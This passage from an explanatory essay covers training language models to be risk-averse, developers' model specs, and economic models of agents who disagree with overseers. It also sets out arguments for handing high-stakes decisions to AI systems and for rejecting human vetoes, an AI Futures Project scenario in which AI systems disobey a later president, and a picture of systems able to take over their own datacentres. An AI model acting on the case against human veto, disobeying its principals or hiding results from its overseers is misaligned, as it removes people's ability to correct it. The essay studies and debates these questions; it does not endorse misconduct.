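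Forethought accepts part of this objection and advises companies not to combine such caution with the aim of maximising welfare. It thinks the combination is much safer in a system whose main aim is to follow instructions within fixed rules, because the worst outcome for such a system is a serious breach of its instructions. Companies would still try to give their systems good aims, with the caution as a backup. But this assumes training can make a system very cautious about its own money without making it timid or selfish in other ways.

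### Training at low stakes, testing at high stakes

The plan also depends on whether caution learned on small gambles carries over to enormous stakes. Developers can let a system choose between a guaranteed $4 and an even chance of $10, but they can't safely give it a real chance to take over the world.

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) tested this with hypothetical money in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on gambles with prizes of up to $100, then gave it choices with astronomically large prizes. One option, which they labelled "Cooperate", offered a good chance of a modest sum, while a riskier one offered a smaller chance of a vast sum.

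| Method | How often the model chose "Cooperate" at astronomical stakes |
|---|---|
| No training | 2% |
| Imitating worked examples of cautious choices | about 70% |
| The same, with some examples in which options tied exactly | about 70% |
| Learning from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering, which alters the model's internal activity | 39% |

The caution carried over at least partly across 98 orders of magnitude, and the researchers found similar effects in four other small models. That range is impressive, but a safeguard that fails in about 30% of cases is weak. A model with an independent 70% chance of cooperating in each of ten such choices would cooperate in all ten less than 3% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough. The choices were also hypothetical, and a model's answers about risk can differ considerably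 from how it acts.

Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried describing the desired character instead of giving examples of choices. They wrote first-person statements, such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and included the formula for valuing money. One copy of a model read this description, and a second copy, which did not see it, learned to answer as the first did. They trained two Qwen and two Gemma models this way, using open-ended situations and no choices between gambles.

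On new kinds of questions, such as those using words like "likely" instead of numbers, the best Qwen models trained this way made the cautious choice 90% and 95% of the time on average. Models trained directly on gambles did so 46% to 57% of the time. When models could choose freely how much to risk instead of picking from a menu, those trained on gambles often staked the entire budget. But for the Gemma models, training on gambles worked at least as well. The larger Gemma model also became too cautious, turning down gambles that it should accept under the formula.

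On all four models, statements about what the model is like worked better than procedures of the form "whenever this happens, do that". Adding worked examples usually made the results worse, particularly for Gemma.

The training also had an unintended side effect: all four models became more inclined to choose an immediate reward over a later one. An agent that carried this preference into its work might open a mediocre clinic this year and forgo a better one next year. Ouyang and colleagues found that training models to be harmless, helpful and honest also made them more cautious about money. An overseer who changes one trait should therefore test the others again.

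Some of the caution also spread to decisions made for other people. It spread strongly to choices about computing time in the Gemma models and more weakly to choices about saving lives or a user's money. Dhoot and colleagues treat this as a sign that the training generalises. But it is a fault for a user who wants bolder investments, because Forethought's plan requires a system to keep its own money separate from its employer's.

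### What developers tell models to do when instructions run out

Forethought also proposes that companies state the attitude to risk they want in the documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish such documents and use them in training. The documents also cover what a model should do when no instruction applies.

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic says it generally prefers cultivating good judgement to setting strict rules. If the instructions from a company deploying Claude don't cover a user's request, Claude should normally help in a way that fits the spirit of those instructions. It should also consider the person's goals and unstated standards, not only their literal words. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug probably wants the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices, though it needn't fix them.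 The programmer probably also wouldn't want the program rewritten in another language.

Anthropic's advice on long tasks resembles the reasoning in *The Off-Switch Game*. Waiting for a human answer can waste a lot of time, so Claude should look for ways to ask while it keeps working, or make its choices clear and easy to reverse. It should be most willing to stop and ask just before a destructive action, when a mistake would do the most harm.

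OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026) explains the changes. Faithfulness to human intent is the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm limits set by OpenAI and under human oversight, and should ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people value. OpenAI dropped much of its detailed style guidance, reasoning that more capable models need judgement where instructions don't cover a case. It is also exploring ways to teach models the reasons behind the principles.

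Both companies have moved towards explaining what a model should care about and trusting it to work out the rest. The experiment by Dhoot and colleagues gives this approach some support, since descriptions of character worked better than procedures, though it covered only one trait in four fairly small models. Relying on a model's judgement also brings back the problem of the chief executive and the villages. A model that sincerely tries to serve the board's values still has to guess whether the board would rather treat 1,000 patients in remote villages or 1,500 in a market town, and no developer can answer that for every customer.

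The board could answer it, though, by adding a page of its own to the model's instructions. The agent would put villages without a doctor first, even when a town clinic would treat 50% more patients. It could put up to half the reserve into risky projects, and it would have to ask before closing or merging any clinic. That last rule applies even when the agent doesn't notice that it is unsure.

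## The case for an agent who disagrees with its overseers

The advice to choose an agent who shares the overseer's aims has exceptions. In the cases so far, a less closely matched agent did better because she made fewer mistakes or worked harder. But sometimes an overseer gains from the disagreement itself. The standard example in economics is a central bank.

### A central banker who dislikes inflation more than society does

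Workers and employers often settle wages a year or more ahead, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than expected, labour becomes cheaper relative to the prices firms charge, so firms hire more people and output rises. Governments are therefore tempted to create more inflation than people expect. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) asked what kind of central banker a society should appoint, given this temptation.

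Suppose each point of unexpected inflation raises output by 1%, and society's loss is

π² + λ(*y* − *k*)²

where π is inflation and *y* is how far output stands above its normal level, both in per cent. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Time Inconsistency and the Inflation Bias* (2014) uses a similar formula. Society would like output to be *k* above normal, perhaps because taxes discourage people from working, and λ is the weight it puts on output.

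Let λ be 1 and *k* be 2. If everyone expected no inflation, a banker who shared these aims would choose 1%, because that raises output by 1% and cuts the loss from 4 to 2. But people who know her aims won't expect zero. If they expect 1%, she will choose 1.5%, and if they expect 1.5%, she will choose 1.75%. Expectations match her choice only at 2%. Output is then back at its normal level and the loss is 8, twice what it would have been if people had believed a promise of zero inflation and she had kept it.

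In general, expected inflation is λ*k*. A banker whose own λ is 0.25 would lower it from 2% to 0.5% without reducing average output, because people would expect the lower rate.

She does worse when something unexpected happens. Suppose an oil shortage would cut output by 5% if inflation stayed as expected. A banker can reduce the loss to 1/(1 + λ) of that amount by letting inflation rise. With a λ of 1, the loss is 50% of the original, so output falls by 2.5%, while with a λ of 0.25 it is 80%, so output falls by 4%.

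The table sums both effects for an economy whose shocks have a standard deviation of 2%. It leaves out a loss of 4 that no banker can avoid, because output can't stay above normal on average.

| Banker's weight on output (λ) | Average inflation | Share of a shock that output absorbs | Society's remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the same as society's) | 2% | 50% | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 1% | 67% | 3.2 |
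| 0.31 | 0.6% | 76% | 2.9 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 80% | 3.0 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 4.0 |

The best banker gives output some weight, but less than a third as much as society does. Rogoff proved more generally that the ideal banker gives inflation extra, but not unlimited, weight. The banker with a λ of 0.25 would do worse than one who shared society's aims if shocks had a standard deviation above about 4.6%.

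Society might get the same benefit without appointing a banker who disagrees with it about output. *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes giving the bank an inflation target below the rate society wants. In the example, a banker with society's own λ and a target of −2% would produce zero inflation on average and still soften each shock by half. The remaining loss would be 2.0, lower than for any banker in the table, if a change in output this year doesn't carry over into the next.

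Herrendorf and Lockwood reply in *Rogoff's Conservative Central Banker Restored* that the temptation to inflate may vary from year to year, because wage-setters learn something about coming shocks before they set wages. If targets and contracts can't fully offset this variation, a banker who gives inflation extra weight is still the best choice, even alongside a target. The stakes may be high, since Afrouzi, Halac and colleagues found with a more modern model in *Monetary Policy without Commitment* that a central bank that can't commit itself does much more damage than one that keeps to an inflation target.

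### Overseers who cannot keep their own promises

Rogoff's argument applies to any overseer who benefits when others believe a promise it will later want to break. Suppose the nonprofit's board tells its ten clinic managers that it won't rescue a clinic that overspends. Rescuing a clinic costs $50,000, and the board values keeping it open at $80,000, so the board always pays. The managers know this, so every clinic overspends, which wastes $500,000 a year. If the board left the decision to a chief executive who valued an open clinic at only $40,000, she would refuse to pay, and the managers would keep to their budgets. If floods ruined three clinics in a year, she would refuse to rescue those too. That would cost the board $90,000 by its own values, but it would still come out $410,000 ahead.

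If the board instead adopted a strict rule against rescues, that rule would be as incomplete as any other set of instructions, as Rogoff points out in *Social Institutions for Overcoming Monetary Policy Credibility Problems*. A vague exception invites abuse, and a detailed one may be too complicated for outsiders to tell whether the government is following it.

However, this solution fails if the agent obeys every order at once. The clinic managers would appeal to the board, the board would order a rescue, and the chief executive would pay. Some economists similarly object that a government will immediately overrule any central bank that seriously opposes it. Rogoff takes this objection seriously but thinks legislatures move too slowly to overrule the bank in time. Congress may complain about interest rates once wages are set, since by then it wants more inflation, but it will still reappoint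 the banker to keep next year's inflation expectations low. The arrangement works even if Congress can revoke the bank's powers, as long as revoking them takes so long that surprise inflation would no longer be useful.

An obedient agent can therefore help only if the overseer delays its own orders. The nonprofit's board might require two votes, three months apart, before it can order a rescue. The board could then correct a chief executive who turned out to be far too harsh, but not in time to rescue the manager who had overspent that week.

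Other people also have to know what the agent will do. One critic of Rogoff's proposal argued that the public can never be certain of a central banker's preferences. Rogoff replied that people can make a reasonable guess from her career, her past statements and whether her friends are bankers. People could question an AI agent directly, though its answers may not match what it does.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, sees a similar use for AI systems. The United States and China might both want to promise to respect each other's sovereignty forever, but neither can rely on the other's future leaders to keep that promise. The group thinks suitably trained AI systems could enforce it. On this one matter, the systems would have to disobey a later president who ordered them to break the promise. Congress can eventually replace a central banker, but such a treaty is useful only if neither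 side can replace the systems that enforce it. If its terms proved to be a mistake, both countries would have to agree to change them.

### Advisers who think the overseer is wrong

The central banker's goals differ from society's. An adviser who differs from an overseer only in her beliefs can also be useful, because she has a reason to look for evidence to persuade the overseer. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) mentions Galileo, who needed to persuade people that the earth moves. He did this by working out why someone in a closed cabin on a smoothly sailing ship can't tell that the ship is moving.

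Suppose the board thinks the right amount to spend on the towns is $500,000 and the chief executive thinks it is $600,000. They share the same values, and each thinks their own estimate has a typical error of $100,000. The chief executive could survey the towns' needs. The survey would have the same typical error, so each would move halfway from their own estimate towards its result.

She expects a survey result of about $600,000, which would raise the board's figure to $550,000. If we count the loss from a $100,000 error as 1, she expects the survey to cut the loss from 2 to 0.75, a gain of 1.25. An adviser who agreed with the board would expect it to cut the loss from 1 to 0.5, a gain of 0.5. The adviser who disagrees therefore has two and a half times as much reason to do the work.

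But she may not report what she finds. Che and Kartik assume that an adviser can hide evidence but cannot fake it. Even after a survey, she would want to spend $50,000 more than the board, so she would prefer to hide a moderately disappointing result. She would report a terrible one, because it would convince her to spend less too.

When she says she has no results, the board will suspect that she is hiding them. If her surveys succeed half the time, the board will spend about $485,000 when she reports nothing, and she will hide any result that would lead it to spend between $385,000 and $485,000. By the board's reckoning, she would hide more than a third of her successful surveys, and the board would lose about a fifth of the information it could have gained from them. To be as useful as an adviser who agrees with the board and succeeds half the time, she would have to succeed about 63%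 of the time. She has an added reason to succeed more often, because she can overcome the board's suspicion only by showing it results.

Che and Kartik prove that an overseer always does better with an adviser who disagrees slightly than with one who agrees completely. They don't find this for advisers with different values. If the chief executive shared the board's estimate but always wanted to spend $100,000 more, she would not expect a survey to bring the board closer to her view. In one of their numerical examples, a small difference in values makes the overseer worse off, and only a large one helps.

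The two kinds of difference can also cancel out. Suppose the chief executive thinks the towns need $100,000 more than the board does, but she cares more about the villages and would take $50,000 off whatever figure she thought the board should choose. After seeing a survey, they would both want to spend the same amount, so she would have no reason to hide it. She would still gain 50% more from doing the survey than an adviser who agreed with the board about everything.

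All these benefits depend on the board keeping the decision. If the chief executive could set the spending herself, she would spend $600,000 without a survey, and a survey would gain her only 0.5. Aghion and Tirole reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that giving an agent authority encourages it to investigate. In their model, though, nobody acts without information, so an agent can't act on a hunch.

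An obedient adviser would hand over every result if the board ordered it to, so the board would get the extra effort that disagreement motivates without the selective reporting. But if an AI adviser would search hard without that motive, the board in Che and Kartik's model does better with an adviser that agrees with it. The overseer could still ask a second system to play devil's advocate.

### Handing over to AI systems that reflect on morality

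Rogoff's banker and Che and Kartik's adviser are useful by the overseer's own standards. A bolder argument is that the overseer's standards may be wrong. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, Bentham's Bulldog (2026), a blogger who was then a visiting scholar at Forethought, argues that people should eventually let AI systems make most high-stakes decisions, and that these systems should change their values in response to good moral arguments. The essay gives three reasons. AI systems could be more virtuous than people because evolution didn't limit their compassion or honesty. They could also be much more intelligent, and fast enough to keep up with rapid technological change.

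The essay lists six conditions that AI systems should meet first.

| Condition | What people should look for |
|---|---|
| Alignment | Good behaviour even when the systems could get away with bad behaviour, or direct evidence of their motives |
| Philosophical ability | A real interest in moral truth, with some views that people don't hold |
| No lock-in | Willingness to keep revising their values |
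| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons |
| Intelligence | Immense superiority to people before they take over most decisions |
| Testing | Success at smaller jobs, such as running a company, and then a period of advising people on important decisions |

The case rests on how much value a moral mistake could destroy. Past societies accepted slavery and torture, and Bentham's Bulldog thinks it would be suspicious if ours were the first to avoid any such error. Bentham's Bulldog guesses that a future shaped by a compromise between reasonable moral views would have less than a tenth of the value of the best possible one, and that a future nobody deliberately steered would have less than a hundredth. If a failed handoff of control were merely worthless, a 1% chance of reaching the best future would be enough to justify the handoff over leaving the future unsteered.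 But a failed handoff could be far worse than worthless, and nobody can measure any of these quantities.

Bentham's Bulldog rejects the compromise of letting people veto AI systems' decisions, arguing that Magnus Carlsen would not play better chess if a beginner could veto his moves. People would also be most likely to veto the changes they most needed to make, such as taking the suffering of wild animals seriously. But in chess, Carlsen and the beginner agree on what counts as winning. If an AI system wanted to spend a nation's wealth on wild animals, people could not tell from its skill at other tasks whether it had discovered a moral truth or just had different values.

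The essay replies that people have reason to want whatever they would want if they were wiser. Someone about to drink a glass of poison has a reason not to, even if she doesn't know what is in it. Telling her would be enough to change her mind, but someone could know every fact about wild animals and still put people first. The essay answers that if there are moral truths, that person ought to follow them anyway, and if there are none, the systems should look for a compromise between the values people would hold after careful thought. People would ask the systems whether there are moral truths after establishing that the systems were good at philosophy, but philosophers disagree about the standards for judging that ability.

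Bentham's Bulldog would like an early handoff to be reversible, through a legal process similar to a constitutional convention, but points out that human power can be hard to reverse too. Suppose continued human control is worth 10, a good handoff 100 and a bad one −100, and there is an 80% chance that a handoff would be good. Handing over now is worth 60 on average. Waiting for tests that reveal whether it would be good is worth 82, so waiting is better unless the delay reduces that value by more than 22. If people could undo a bad handoff immediately and return to human control, handing over now would also be worth 82. So people should insist on better tests when they are less sure of being able to take power back. The essay's proposal to give AI systems political rights would make taking power back harder, since people would need the votes of the systems they wanted to remove.

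### Deferring to AI systems that are just capable enough

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research also expects people to defer to AI systems, but mostly because refusing will become impractical. Companies and countries that keep making decisions themselves will fall behind, and beyond a certain level of capability they won't be able to restrain a hostile system anyway. He thinks deferring in a rush would be very dangerous and would much prefer more time. But he also worries that developers will find handing over control so frightening that they put off preparing for it while they build more powerful systems.

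He prefers systems only slightly more capable than the work requires, though they would work more slowly than the best ones available. He thinks this matters little. Systems about as capable as top human experts might already work more than 30 times as fast as people. People would need months to make deferring safe, so it would make little difference whether the systems then worked 20 or 500 times as fast. Once in charge, the systems could also decide for themselves whether to hand control to something more capable.

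The first systems don't have to be perfect, because part of their job is to improve the next ones. Greenblatt hopes they can start in what he calls a "Basin of Good Deference". Any system in the basin is aligned, wise and competent enough to make successors that are better in all three ways.

A made-up rule shows why the initial bias matters. Suppose a system with a bias of *b* gives its successor a bias of 5*b*², because a more biased system is worse at correcting bias.

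| First system | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.000003 |
| 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.44 |

The edge of this basin is at 0.20, so a bias of 0.19 shrinks from one agent to the next while a bias of 0.21 grows. The two would be hard to tell apart by testing. In the earlier model of spending on the towns, both were small enough for the board to delegate a single decision. An agent that the board can trust with a decision may therefore still be too biased to train its successor.

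Greenblatt is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, but unsure how it works or how hard it is to reach. If the first systems start well inside it and their developer has about a month's lead over rivals, he thinks they would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. Keeping later systems inside the basin might take almost no extra work, or ten times as much work as making them more capable. People could make up for the first systems' weaknesses, for instance by making the strategic decisions, until later systems could take over.

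Greenblatt would leave long-run questions of value to people, such as how to govern Earth and what to do with the rest of the universe. The AI systems would deal with urgent dangers and stay open to correction by a group of people or a human-run institution. This gives each generation a fixed standard to follow, whereas the systems that Bentham's Bulldog wants would revise their standards as they went. The proposal doesn't settle which people should do the correcting, and one of his examples, some part of the US government, might not satisfy other countries.

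People could also change course later as long as the systems accepted correction. He doesn't see much hope of recovery if the systems were working against people, even if those systems were relatively weak. Urgent choices may also limit people's options on long-run questions they hope to settle later. A system that negotiates a treaty to prevent a war next month may also decide who governs for the next century.

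### Trust too early, decisions too late

Kokotajlo's group expects people to hand over some kinds of control too early and others too late. It predicts a period in which AI systems run their own datacentres and improve themselves, so they could take over if they wanted to. Officials would still insist on approving every step, even though the systems could solve many of the world's problems faster and better than people. People would be taking most of the risk of a handoff and getting little of the benefit.

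The group is unsure of this forecast because the nonprofit board's problem may make it right for people to keep control of the decisions. Justified caution and needless delay look the same from outside, since in both cases people overrule advice from more capable systems. An observer couldn't tell whether people were deciding "too late" without knowing whether the advice served the people receiving it.

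People have some reason to err on the side of handing over decisions too late, because they may be unable to take back decisions they hand over too early, whoever is then making them. If they wait, they can still hand over the decisions next year, though the delay may lead to deaths in the meantime.

### Decisions that should stay with people

Some critics would reserve certain decisions for humans however good AI systems become. In *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita*, an address on 30 October, Pope Leo XIV (2026) said that people must never delegate some decisions. *Pope Leo says AI ‘must be disarmed’ ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) quotes an English version of the address, in which he said that decisions about human life, freedom and the use of force must stay under "effective, informed, and responsible human oversight". He also encouraged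 the states due to meet in Geneva that November to take concrete steps towards banning lethal autonomous weapons.

This argument applies even if machines make decisions at least as well as people do. Leo XIV holds that machines are tools, with no experiences and no first-hand knowledge of love or responsibility. A person whom a system puts on a list of suspects risks being treated as just another piece of data. If systems had legal personhood, people they harmed would confront a faceless entity, and the humans responsible could hide behind it.

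Bentham's Bulldog takes the opposite view of rights, partly because future digital minds might vastly outnumber people. If these minds can suffer, ignoring them could be the worst moral error in history. But if Leo XIV is right that they experience nothing, giving them votes would take power from everyone who does have experiences. Neither side can settle this disagreement by pointing to how well AI systems make decisions.

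Keeping a human in charge can also lead to more civilian deaths, as it would if an AI system mistook civilians for soldiers less often than the officers making the decisions. Leo XIV judges the arrangement by the dignity of the people affected and by whether someone is accountable for what happens to them, while Bentham's Bulldog would judge it mainly by its results.

Leo XIV's standard is also harder to meet than a rule requiring human approval of each strike. If officers caught an AI system's mistakes as rarely as the radiologists reading mammograms did, even the most experienced officers would miss more than half of them. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that "informed" oversight would also require officers to judge the evidence before they see the system's answer.

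A human veto makes more sense for military strikes than for chess moves. A chess player has to move, but an officer who refuses to approve a strike leaves the target alive, and somebody can review the case again tomorrow. The veto can't cause a wrongful strike, though it can block justified ones. This argument doesn't hold for missile defense, where refusing to fire can also kill people and an officer may have only seconds to decide.
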